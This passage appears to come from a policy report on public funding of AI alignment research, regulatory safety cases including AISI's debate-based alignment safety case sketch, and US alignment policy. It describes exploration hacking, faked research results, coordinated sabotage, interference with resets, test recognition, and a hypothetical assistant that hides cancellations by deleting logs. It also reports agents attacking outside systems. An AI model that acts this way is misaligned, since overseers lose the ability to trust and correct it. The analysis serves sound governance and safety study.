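The other two projects are more theoretical. Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is seeking mathematical guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together, which is close to Critch's worry about how such systems interact. Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, will generate training data from simulated physics, where researchers know the true answer and can check whether a model has really learned it.

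Australia's institute joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, but the announcements don't give the size of its contribution. Apart from the Alignment Project, UK AISI's *Grants* lists a Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 per project and a completed competition that chose 20 projects on risks to society and infrastructure.

| Programme | Amount | Announced | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
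| US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | about $20 million, partly private | 2023 | Safety of all kinds of systems that learn |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 2024 | Mathematical proof of safety, and recently secure software |
| AISI's Challenge Fund | £5 million | March 2025 | Mainly misuse and protection of critical systems |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly private | July 2025 to February 2026 | Alignment and control |
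| CIFAR's four projects | C$1 million, as part of the Alignment Project | February 2026 | Alignment theory and measurement |

### How large is the public share?

The Alignment Project has 16 backers. Five are government bodies, four are technology companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic), six are private donors or investors, and one, CIFAR, has both public and private supporters. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the £27 million total, so governments provided at most about 79%. If the total also includes the full £5 million in AWS credits, which is unclear from the announcements, that limit falls to about 61%. The actual government share is below whichever limit applies, because Anthropic, Microsoft and the private donors also contributed.

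The institutes' budgets are larger but cover much more than alignment. Britain gave the taskforce that became AISI £100 million in 2023, and Congress set aside about $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Most of the institutes' published work concerns cyberattacks, weapons and safeguards, so counting all this money as alignment funding would greatly overstate the total.

The British fund was worth about $20 million when it opened, which immediately made it a major source of money for researchers outside companies. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

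Private money has grown since then. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the non-profit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), or about £27 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift. A single private donor has given one organisation roughly as much as the whole Alignment Project shared among 60.

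There is no reliable figure for what companies spend on alignment research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company invests heavily in alignment but doesn't say how much. Any total would also depend on what counts as alignment research, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Dafoe's estimates of what safety costs give a rough sense of scale. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, his easy view implies spending $10–100 million on safety, and his medium view implies $100 million to $1 billion. The Alignment Project's roughly $36 million falls within the easy range for one such model, but that money has to fund research on all models.

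Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, asks whether spending on safety can keep up with the industry's growth. The question is reasonable, but the ratio of safety spending to industry spending is less informative than it looks, because much of the industry's money goes on data centres and mathematical research on alignment can be done without them. If solving alignment requires large experiments on frontier models, however, public funds of this size will not be enough.

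For research outside companies, Britain passes the fourth test because its grants are large enough to matter. The evidence from other countries is much weaker, and even in Britain nobody has committed to continuing the fund. Companies probably still pay for most alignment research because they employ so many of the people who do it.

### Does company money compromise the research?

OpenAI provided nearly half of the £12 million in the second wave, and the research it helps pay for concerns products like its own. Capacity reported that some people in the industry warned against relying too much on international technology giants, and quoted Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo. The concern may still be valid, but Boost had a commercial reason to worry because Civo competes with AWS and Microsoft.

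The rules left funders some room for influence. AISI told applicants that some funders might add their own scoring, and that any limits on publication would depend on the funder. Researchers own what they develop, but they must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. This could help spread safety methods, but it could also give the companies in the coalition cheap access to useful work.

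OpenAI says that its grant did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only funded more of the projects that had already passed review. This is plausible because reviewers had assessed the applications before OpenAI's grant became public. Researchers paid from a common fund also have less reason to please any one contributor.

AISI published unflattering results for GPT-6 Astra seven months after OpenAI announced its gift, which is better evidence than OpenAI's assurance.

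Influence over topics is harder to detect. Companies will readily fund research that makes their models more reliable, but may be less willing to fund research on when they should stop building them. A fund that depends on their goodwill could gradually favour the first kind without anyone telling it to. The two research goals predate OpenAI's gift, but Anthropic and AWS were backers from the start.

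The advisory board raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. According to UK AISI, the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus. Bengio is one of them, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is the first project AISI chose to describe. Zico Kolter, another adviser, sits on OpenAI's board. AISI told applicants that it would take conflicts of interest into account, and there is no sign that Bengio helped choose his own project. The field is so small that few experts may have no connection to any applicant or developer. Even so, publishing which advisers withdrew from which decisions would take almost no effort.

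Company involvement gives researchers little access here that they couldn't get otherwise, although such access is the usual argument for it. The fund offers computing time and credits for using models as a paying customer would. These help with experiments, but the announcements include no commitment to let researchers see how developers trained their models or examine unreleased ones. OpenAI itself says that companies are uniquely placed to do research that depends on frontier models. The companies have mostly contributed money and computing power, which a government could provide without them.

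A compulsory levy would be one way to do that. Parliament could charge frontier developers a fee and let AISI decide how to spend it, much as some regulators charge the industries they supervise. Companies could not then withdraw their support after an unwelcome finding. But a levy requires legislation, which takes time, whereas OpenAI's money arrived in time for the first round.

### Why governments say they pay

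Ministers justified the Alignment Project mainly on grounds of security, public trust and the adoption of AI. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at its launch, said that the work would protect the public from the most serious risks and help to deliver growth, better public services and jobs. The UK government added that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", a lack of trust. When it announced the Challenge Fund a few months earlier, it had also promised stronger defences and more public confidence in AI.

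The emphasis on trust was stronger in February 2026. Narayan, the AI minister, said that people had to trust AI before the country could benefit fully from it, and that alignment research dealt with this problem directly. When CIFAR announced its four projects, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of long-term economic resilience and global leadership.

However, people can trust a misaligned system or distrust an aligned one. Patients would trust the surgery's assistant if they never heard about the cancellations it had hidden, and they might stop trusting a well-behaved one after a newspaper story about a different product. A government that mainly wanted adoption could get some of it from a reassuring label, and would have a reason to lose interest in alignment once people were using AI anyway. The security argument is more durable because a misaligned system with access to a power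 station is dangerous whether or not the public trusts it.

Officials may talk about jobs and growth because those arguments persuade a finance ministry, so their speeches are an imperfect guide to their motives. The choice of projects suggests longer-term aims, since a government is unlikely to commission a new theory of training dynamics to improve public confidence by next year.

Ministers made a better economic argument only in passing. If one company pays for a method that makes every model safer, its competitors benefit without sharing the cost, so each company has a reason to spend too little. Governments often fund basic research for this reason. The argument fits Dafoe's view of AI risks as externalities, and it doesn't depend on whether people trust chatbots. Its weakness is that taxpayers pay to fix the products of very rich companies. In aviation, by contrast, the public helps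 pay for research on metals, but manufacturers pay to show that their own wings are strong enough.

Governments can also fund research instead of making a harder decision. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the government coordinated its preparations for a loss of control over AI. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) cited AISI's research and the Alignment Project, and said that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. Both programmes may well make loss of control less likely, but neither sets out what a hospital, a bank or a government department should do if it happens.

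## Can safety cases turn alignment into something a regulator can judge?

Even if alignment research goes well, somebody in government may still have to decide whether a particular model is aligned enough for a particular job. The laws on frontier AI mostly leave that judgement to developers, and testing cannot prove that a model will never misbehave. Regulators of other dangerous industries have long faced a similar difficulty. They require the operator to produce a *safety case*, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that its plant is safe, and to defend it against challenges from experts.

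In Britain, much of the practice of writing safety cases grew out of accidents. Explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Earlier offshore rules had largely specified which equipment companies had to fit. Under a safety case, the company chooses its own equipment but has to convince the regulator that the choice is good enough. Nuclear operators and suppliers of military aircraft also write safety cases.

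In 2024, AISI adopted a Ministry of Defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". An assistant that is safe at a GP surgery where a receptionist checks its work may not be safe at a hospital where nobody does.

### How the argument fits together

Suppose the maker of the surgery's assistant wants to show that the assistant will not seriously harm patients while managing routine appointments. This top claim is too broad to test directly, so the maker divides it into sub-claims. One might be that the assistant rarely cancels an appointment without approval, which test runs could support. Another might be that staff will notice and reverse any such cancellation in time, which could be supported by a drill in which staff look for planted cancellations.

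A *defeater* is a possibility that, if true, would undermine the evidence. For example, the assistant might delete its log entries, so that staff who passed the drill would still miss real cancellations. The maker must show what it has done about each defeater, or why that defeater doesn't matter. It must also argue that the sub-claims together are enough to support the main claim. If the assistant could phone patients and talk them into cancelling, both sub-claims might be true and patients could still lose their appointments.

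This structure helps an official who could not build the assistant, because it shows which steps the conclusion depends on. The official can accept the test runs, reject the drill, and ask for a better one.

AISI thought that capability tests were enough for the models of 2024, which could not do certain kinds of severe harm. Once a model can do such harm, its developer needs another argument. An *alignment safety case* is an argument that a system will not take egregiously harmful actions on its own, although it could.

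### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues (2025), all then at AISI, describe *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* as the first detailed sketch of such a case. They call it a sketch because several steps rely on research that nobody has done yet.

The sketch describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research. One copy answers the staff's questions and cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the system fakes a result or hides a flaw, and the company relies on the work.

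The company can't simply reward good papers during training, because its staff may not be able to tell which papers are good. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person, or a model that imitates a person's judgement, decides which one won. The judge is weaker than the debaters, but each debater helps the judge find the other's mistakes.

A complicated answer rests on many smaller claims. If each claim depended on three others and the argument went ten levels deep, a judge would have to check 59,049 endpoints to cover everything. The debaters instead choose one path through the argument, and the judge rules only on its endpoint. Buhl and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, in which strong players follow one sequence of moves but the result still gives some information about the others. The safety case then has to show, in several steps, that this shortcut produces an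 honest system.

The debaters must first have learned to play well. Training should bring them close to an *equilibrium*, a state in which neither debater could expect a higher reward by changing its policy. Engineers can see when training stops producing improvements, but the debaters may have settled into a mediocre style of play without discovering that one of them could win more by playing differently.

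The debaters might also avoid a good strategy on purpose, which is called *exploration hacking*. A debater might know a winning counterargument but never use it, to keep people from learning of it or training from reinforcing it. The same agent plays both sides, so the opponent might hold back too. Buhl and colleagues therefore want an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up substantial rewards. One of their ideas is to train another model to predict how much reward untried strategies would bring. They admit they do not know how to get a robust guarantee.

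Good play must also be honest, which here means giving correct answers. In earlier forms of debate, a dishonest debater could force a draw by offering an argument so tangled that neither side could find the flaw in a reasonable time. The sketch uses a newer design, in which one debater breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The authors were optimistic that this would make tangled arguments a losing strategy. But the design needs *stability*, which means that small changes in those estimates must not change the final answer. The sketch leaves the space for evidence of stability blank. Where stability fails, the system gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful.

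Human judges' shared biases are also a problem, because they will not average out over a long training run as random mistakes should. If most people find a confident tone convincing, the debaters will learn to sound confident. Researchers can check verdicts against known answers in mathematics, but not for a question such as which research project looks most promising. The model that imitates the human judges might also deliberately misrepresent them to help the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

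### How many mistakes are too many?

Even a well-trained system will make some mistakes, and it may behave differently once it is in use. In the sketch, the company therefore keeps debating the system's answers and actions during use and retrains it regularly.

This allows a rough bound on the harm. Let *ρ* be the most harm that any single decision can do, *k* the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, *T* the total number of decisions, and *ε′* the share of answers that are wrong when training ends. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total harm, compared with an aligned system, would be at most on the order of

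*ρk*√*T* + *ρε′T*.

Dividing by *T* gives the average harm per decision, *ρk*/√*T* + *ρε′*. Suppose the company retrains after every ten decisions. Ignoring constants, the first term, which depends on retraining, falls from 0.1*ρ* after 10,000 decisions to 0.01*ρ* after a million. The second term stays at *ρε′* however long the system runs. With an error rate of 1%, the company could promise only that average harm would stay near 1% of the worst harm one decision could cause. That may be acceptable if the worst decision wastes an afternoon, but not if it could start an epidemic.

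The last step is to show that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. Suppose each run in the data centre involves 1,000 actions, 1% of which are wrong, and a convincing fake paper would take at least 20 wrong actions. If the errors were independent, only about 0.3% of runs would contain that many. But a system trying to sabotage the work could behave perfectly in nine runs and take 100 wrong actions in the tenth, and its average would still be 1%.

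The company resets the data centre partly to prevent coordination between runs, but the paper concedes that the system might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

| What must be true | What the sketch offers | What was missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters play close to the best possible game | Signs that training has stopped improving them, and results for simpler games | An exploration guarantee, and proof that normal training can find such play in realistic time |
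| The best play gives correct answers | Theory about debate and a new design | Evidence of stability |
| Judges share few biases | Trial debates and comparison with known answers | Confidence outside fields with checkable answers, and a standard for how little bias is enough |
| The error rate stays low in use | Regular retraining | A method for settings where a single error could be catastrophic |
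| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | An offline data centre, resets and repeated checks of each paper | Assurance against coordination and slow, subtle sabotage |

Experiments offered only modest support for debate. In some, debate helped judges answer more accurately when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but this benefit had not carried over to settings without that gap. The authors concluded that their argument was "not strong with current techniques". They also left open how far honest answers translate into aligned actions. For example, an assistant might wrongly cancel all of Tuesday's appointments and still truthfully tell the receptionist that it had done so.

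### The policy question behind AISI's research

Such a frank list of gaps is useful to a funder. Pfau (2025) explained in an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, that AISI's alignment team broke broad safety claims into smaller problems that people could work on in parallel. For example, a game theorist could study when training reaches an equilibrium, without first having to master the rest of alignment.

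According to Buhl and colleagues, the sketch was the basis for the alignment section of AISI's research agenda. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* says the institute wants its research to inform policymakers, shape standards and help developers make their models safer. The institute's autonomous systems team also uses safety case sketches, along with methods from nuclear power and aviation, to work out which future abilities would make today's precautions inadequate, and then builds tests for those abilities.

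The same approach influenced the Alignment Project's grants. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of the fund's questions concerned debate and other ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and promises to develop other areas in the same detail.

This is probably the best example of the nesting framing in practice. A government body asked what a developer would have to show before anyone could rely on its model, and the answer shaped a programme of technical research.

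Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, had proposed debate with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018, five years before AISI existed. So AISI partly hired people who already had a research programme. The policy question probably changed what they had to prove about debate, though it did not produce the technique. A researcher at a company could publish just an experiment in which debate improved accuracy, but researchers making a safety case also have to explain whether the error rate is low enough for a stated use and what happens when the system is wrong.

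No British regulator yet had a legal need for the answer, either, but AISI anticipated one. This fits Critch's advice that researchers should prepare for demands on AI before governments make them, although he had imagined academics rather than civil servants doing this.

### Companies start to write them

Some companies adopted the idea before any legislature did. Buhl and colleagues report that by early 2025, Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future systems that crossed certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised similar documents. The risk reports in Anthropic's February 2026 policy can serve as partial safety cases where they argue from evidence to a conclusion about one model. If a report only listed test results, the official reading it would have to construct that argument.

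OpenAI went further after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In August it kept its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, or training by reward, on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

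According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a colleague must look for flaws in OpenAI's safety case and write a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all related training. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument, and the company should publish what it learns from investigations of serious misalignment.

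These rules are sensible, and the individual veto is stronger than it may sound, because a majority can't overrule one worried person. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The surgery would still need a separate argument that the finished assistant was safe to use.

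By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI wrote there that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on security and sealed environments while it develops a model. A safety case based on those measures mainly shows that a misaligned model could not do much damage during training. That may be the right argument for now, but it doesn't establish whether the model is aligned.

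At the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also suggested that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open how to enforce the thresholds and what role governments might have. They also argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, a regulator could accept a system's alignment safety case and still have good reason to refuse the system.

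### No regulator requires one yet

No regulator appears to have required a safety case for a frontier model by early December 2026. The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements, according to the lawyer Tam's late-November summary of the American rules in *United States*, and none of the state duties he lists requires proof that a model is safe enough.

Europe comes closest, because the report that a signatory to the EU's Code sends the AI Office already has the main parts of a safety case. But the AI Office does not have to accept the report before the model goes on sale, whereas an offshore operator can't start production until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

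Australia may get closer. Its government announced in November that it would legislate for a regulator of frontier AI companies, supported by the technical staff of the Australian AI Safety Institute. Companies would have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and publish their safety frameworks, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The announcement did not include a draft law, so it is too early to say whether companies would also have to defend an argument for safety.

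Britain's AISI has staff who could judge a safety case but no power to demand one. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted to give AISI a legal footing, and that OpenAI had suggested a central role for AISI in any new British regime.

Anthropic's draft for a US federal law would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas a safety case regime lets a regulator refuse permission because the developer's argument is weak. Developers would test their models, publish reports on them and submit to regular outside review. However, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Department of Commerce could try to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The department would need a strong argument that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that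 California's law calls catastrophic, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

### Persuasive but wrong

Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had missed critical hazards. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that work on the case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades. An AI company could easily make the same assumption about a model that had behaved well for a year.

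OpenAI's dissents are a reasonable defence, provided the people who write them have enough time and don't suffer for being unpopular. Buhl and colleagues also suggest combining independent arguments. If two arguments each had a one in five chance of being wrong and their flaws were unrelated, both would be wrong only one time in 25. But the flaws may well be related, since a clever enough model could undermine several arguments at once by recognising when it is being tested.

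The procedures may matter less than the people who follow them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and said the problem was the company's culture, not a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI companies to be as careful as nuclear plants. A team rushing towards a launch can fill in every section of a safety case without looking hard for reasons to stop.

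In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI blogger thezvi praised OpenAI's guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was wary of their reliance on lists of known risks. The objection is serious because a safety case must include the claim that nothing important is missing, and nobody can test that claim directly. Outside attackers can look for omissions, but their failure to find any is good evidence only if they are skilled and try hard.

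Engineers from older industries might say that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" and left out much of the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for mostly justifying a finished system. In established practice, engineers use the case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this criticism because it applies while a model is still in training, and AISI's sketch also continues while the system is in use. Neither starts at the design stage, when the surgery might decide not to let the assistant cancel appointments.

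### Whose evidence?

Developers gather most of the evidence for a safety case, as oil companies and aircraft makers do for theirs. Developers know their systems best, and a regulator would waste effort by repeating every test. However, a developer can choose which tests to run and when to stop.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations check some of its evidence. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims that closely resemble parts of an alignment safety case. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists these claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not merely because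 a finding is unfavourable. The assessors can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

This improves on unchecked claims, although thezvi argues that it falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Invited evaluators have to negotiate for the remaining evidence, which a regulator with legal powers could demand.

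Models that behave differently when tested are harder to judge, because an outsider's tests may be no better than the developer's. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which training must stop. Apollo's plan to examine internal use also helps, because a model has less reason to suspect that ordinary work is a test. AISI's sketch is meant to avoid the need to catch a model scheming by relying mainly on a theory of what training rewards. But that theory works only with an exploration guarantee, which raises the same difficulty in another form.

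An official can reject a bad safety case without solving any of this, because one important claim without evidence is reason enough. Buhl and colleagues marked several such claims in their own safety case. A regulator that insisted on an alignment safety case for the most dangerous systems would therefore have to refuse them all for now, or accept arguments based on limited abilities, monitoring and sealed environments. Offshore regulators had an easier choice, because engineers already knew how to build a reasonably safe platform when the law began to require proof.

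## How did the United States and China place alignment in national policy?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so whether alignment is treated as part of AI governance depends more on these two governments than on any others. Neither has a national law about misalignment. American policy consists mainly of presidential documents that a later president can cancel. China has strict rules about the content models produce, but its texts on keeping models under human control are mostly advisory.

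### Biden's order and its revocation

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

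An American definition thus listed deceiving overseers alongside biological weapons almost two years before California passed SB 53. But the definition covered what a model could do, so a model able to deceive its overseers would have met it even if it never tried. The surgery's assistant, which deleted a few log entries and got caught, might not have met it.

Biden imposed duties on developers without a new law by using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, their security and the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model fail. Until there was official guidance on these tests, developers had to report results on self-replication only if they had tested for it. The duties covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a level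 that probably no model had reached by then. Commerce proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

The order was therefore a weak form of delegation. Developers chose their own tests and did not have to fix any problems they found, but a federal department would at least have learned some of the results.

The US AI Safety Institute was the other half of Biden's policy. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* dates its founding to November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The institute's early draft guidance for developers dealt with the misuse of dual-use models. In October 2024 Biden told it to arrange voluntary tests of at least two frontier models, including tests of whether they could carry out malicious acts on their own, which was again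 a question of capability. Even before the change of president, American officials were studying dangerous capabilities far more than whether models did what their makers intended.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and asked officials for an action plan. The revocation ended the only federal reporting requirement closely related to alignment, less than 15 months after it began.

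### An institute with three names

The Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise of national security". It promised that CAISI would evaluate and "enhance" American innovation.

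Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted oversight but was not alarmed. He welcomed CAISI's focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation, and asked Congress to give it enough money and authority. CAISI kept its work on weapons and hacking, so his reaction makes sense if one cares mostly about those risks. Before the name change, the institute had also done less alignment work than its name suggested.

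By March 2026, CAISI's chief of staff was presenting five focus areas: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign conditions that favour American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries (NIST, 2026). The list does not mention misalignment, though an official could perhaps include it under secure deployment.

The name then changed again. The Associated Press (2026) called the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms the new name. The Associated Press put the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's.

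CAISI's published mandate covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. CAISI must concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST mentions neither alignment nor loss of control in the mandate. The word "demonstrable" was presumably meant to discourage speculation about future machines, but it no longer excludes misalignment very convincingly, because AISI's own test agents acted against real people on the live internet in July 2026.

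One item in the mandate requires CAISI to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the systems of foreign adversaries. Officials are worried about what a Chinese developer might have put there on purpose, although the search resembles a test for sabotage. A model with a deliberate backdoor does what its developer wants, so it can be both aligned and dangerous. The mandate does not tell CAISI to look for covert behaviour in American models, where it would more likely be an accident.

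The centre's work is somewhat broader than its mandate. Its research blog covers models that cheat on evaluations. In October 2026, the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in which agents break their operators' rules without being told to, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### What was left in the Action Plan

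The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The plan is mainly about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. But it also recommends investing in "AI interpretability, control, and robustness", which means understanding how models work, keeping them within limits and making them hard to trick.

America's AI Action Plan says that engineers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, so it is hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. The plan therefore proposes a research programme on these problems, led by the military research agency DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also proposes giving this research priority in the next national research plan and holding a hackathon in which academics would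 look for faults in AI systems.

This argument is stronger than it may look. Britain's ministers mostly justified alignment research by public trust, which a government can sometimes win without fixing the technology, but that wouldn't satisfy a general who needs a drone to follow orders. The argument also works for officials who think talk of human extinction is nonsense, so it might survive another change of president.

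However, the White House attached no budget or deadline to the recommendation and placed no duty on developers, so companies could ignore even excellent work funded by DARPA. It is also unclear how much of the programme the agencies have carried out, and much military research never becomes public.

The plan also called for agencies to add AI to their existing incident-response procedures, to limit the harm to critical services if AI systems failed (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). NIST has since considered covering misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions in a separate part of its incident guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Officials who would not have set up an alignment office thus came to the subject through ordinary cybersecurity procedures, though rather late in the process, since a response begins only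 after a model has misbehaved.

The plan did use the word "alignment" about models, but to mean agreement with a political position. It asked CAISI to study how far Chinese models showed "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

### The government as a customer

On the day the plan appeared, Trump also signed an order against what he called "woke AI" in the federal government. It restricts agencies to buying language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, says a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these principles and failed to fix the problem, the vendor may have to pay for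 the system's removal.

In the order, a government specifies how a model should behave and requires somebody to pay if it doesn't. The surgery's practice manager might likewise require in the contract that the assistant treat patients of all political views alike. If the assistant then favoured one party's voters because of something it learned in training, it would be misaligned in the strict sense, since neither the manager nor the maker wanted that behaviour.

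Yet the neutrality principle would probably not cover this, because it forbids only what developers encode *intentionally*. A rule on misalignment would do nearly the reverse and address behavior that developers did not intend. The truth-seeking principle covers more, because a model can violate it even if nobody intended it to. Vendors can show that they comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing, for example, their instructions to the model and their evaluations, so officials may learn something useful about what a developer intended.

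The same method would work for other behaviour. A federal contract could require a vendor to disclose how often its model hid forbidden actions in tests, and to pay for removing the model if that figure turned out to be false. This would need no new regulator or law from Congress. The administration objects to regulating AI but has already accepted that the state may set terms for the models it buys, so the absence of such a clause reflects its priorities more than its ideology.

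### Vetting without a veto

In 2026 the White House became more interested in seeing AI models before their public release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Trump was due to sign an order in May but cancelled the ceremony after technology figures including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against the order overnight. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted".

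Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. Under it, developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*. A classified benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities, and the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

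The process has little bearing on alignment. If the NSA examined two models with equal hacking skills, the benchmark would give both the same score even if one attacked outsiders without being asked. Testers might notice the attacks in the transcripts, as AISI's staff did, but the order does not direct them to check for such behavior. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) also notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Officials can therefore study a covered model but cannot use this order to block its release.

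The critics' fear in May was partly reasonable, because a licence that depended on a secret test would give officials great power over companies, and outsiders could not tell whether they were using it fairly. The compromise removes that power but keeps the secrecy, so the public gets no decision and no explanation.

### An accord that names alignment

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord, which refers to alignment more directly than any of the other American documents.

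The signatories declared that companies training and deploying frontier models need controls to ensure that "their technology behaves as intended". This is very close to a definition of alignment. Each company promised four layers of checks:

- controls that track the "capabilities and alignment" of its models, both in training and in use, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways"
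- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

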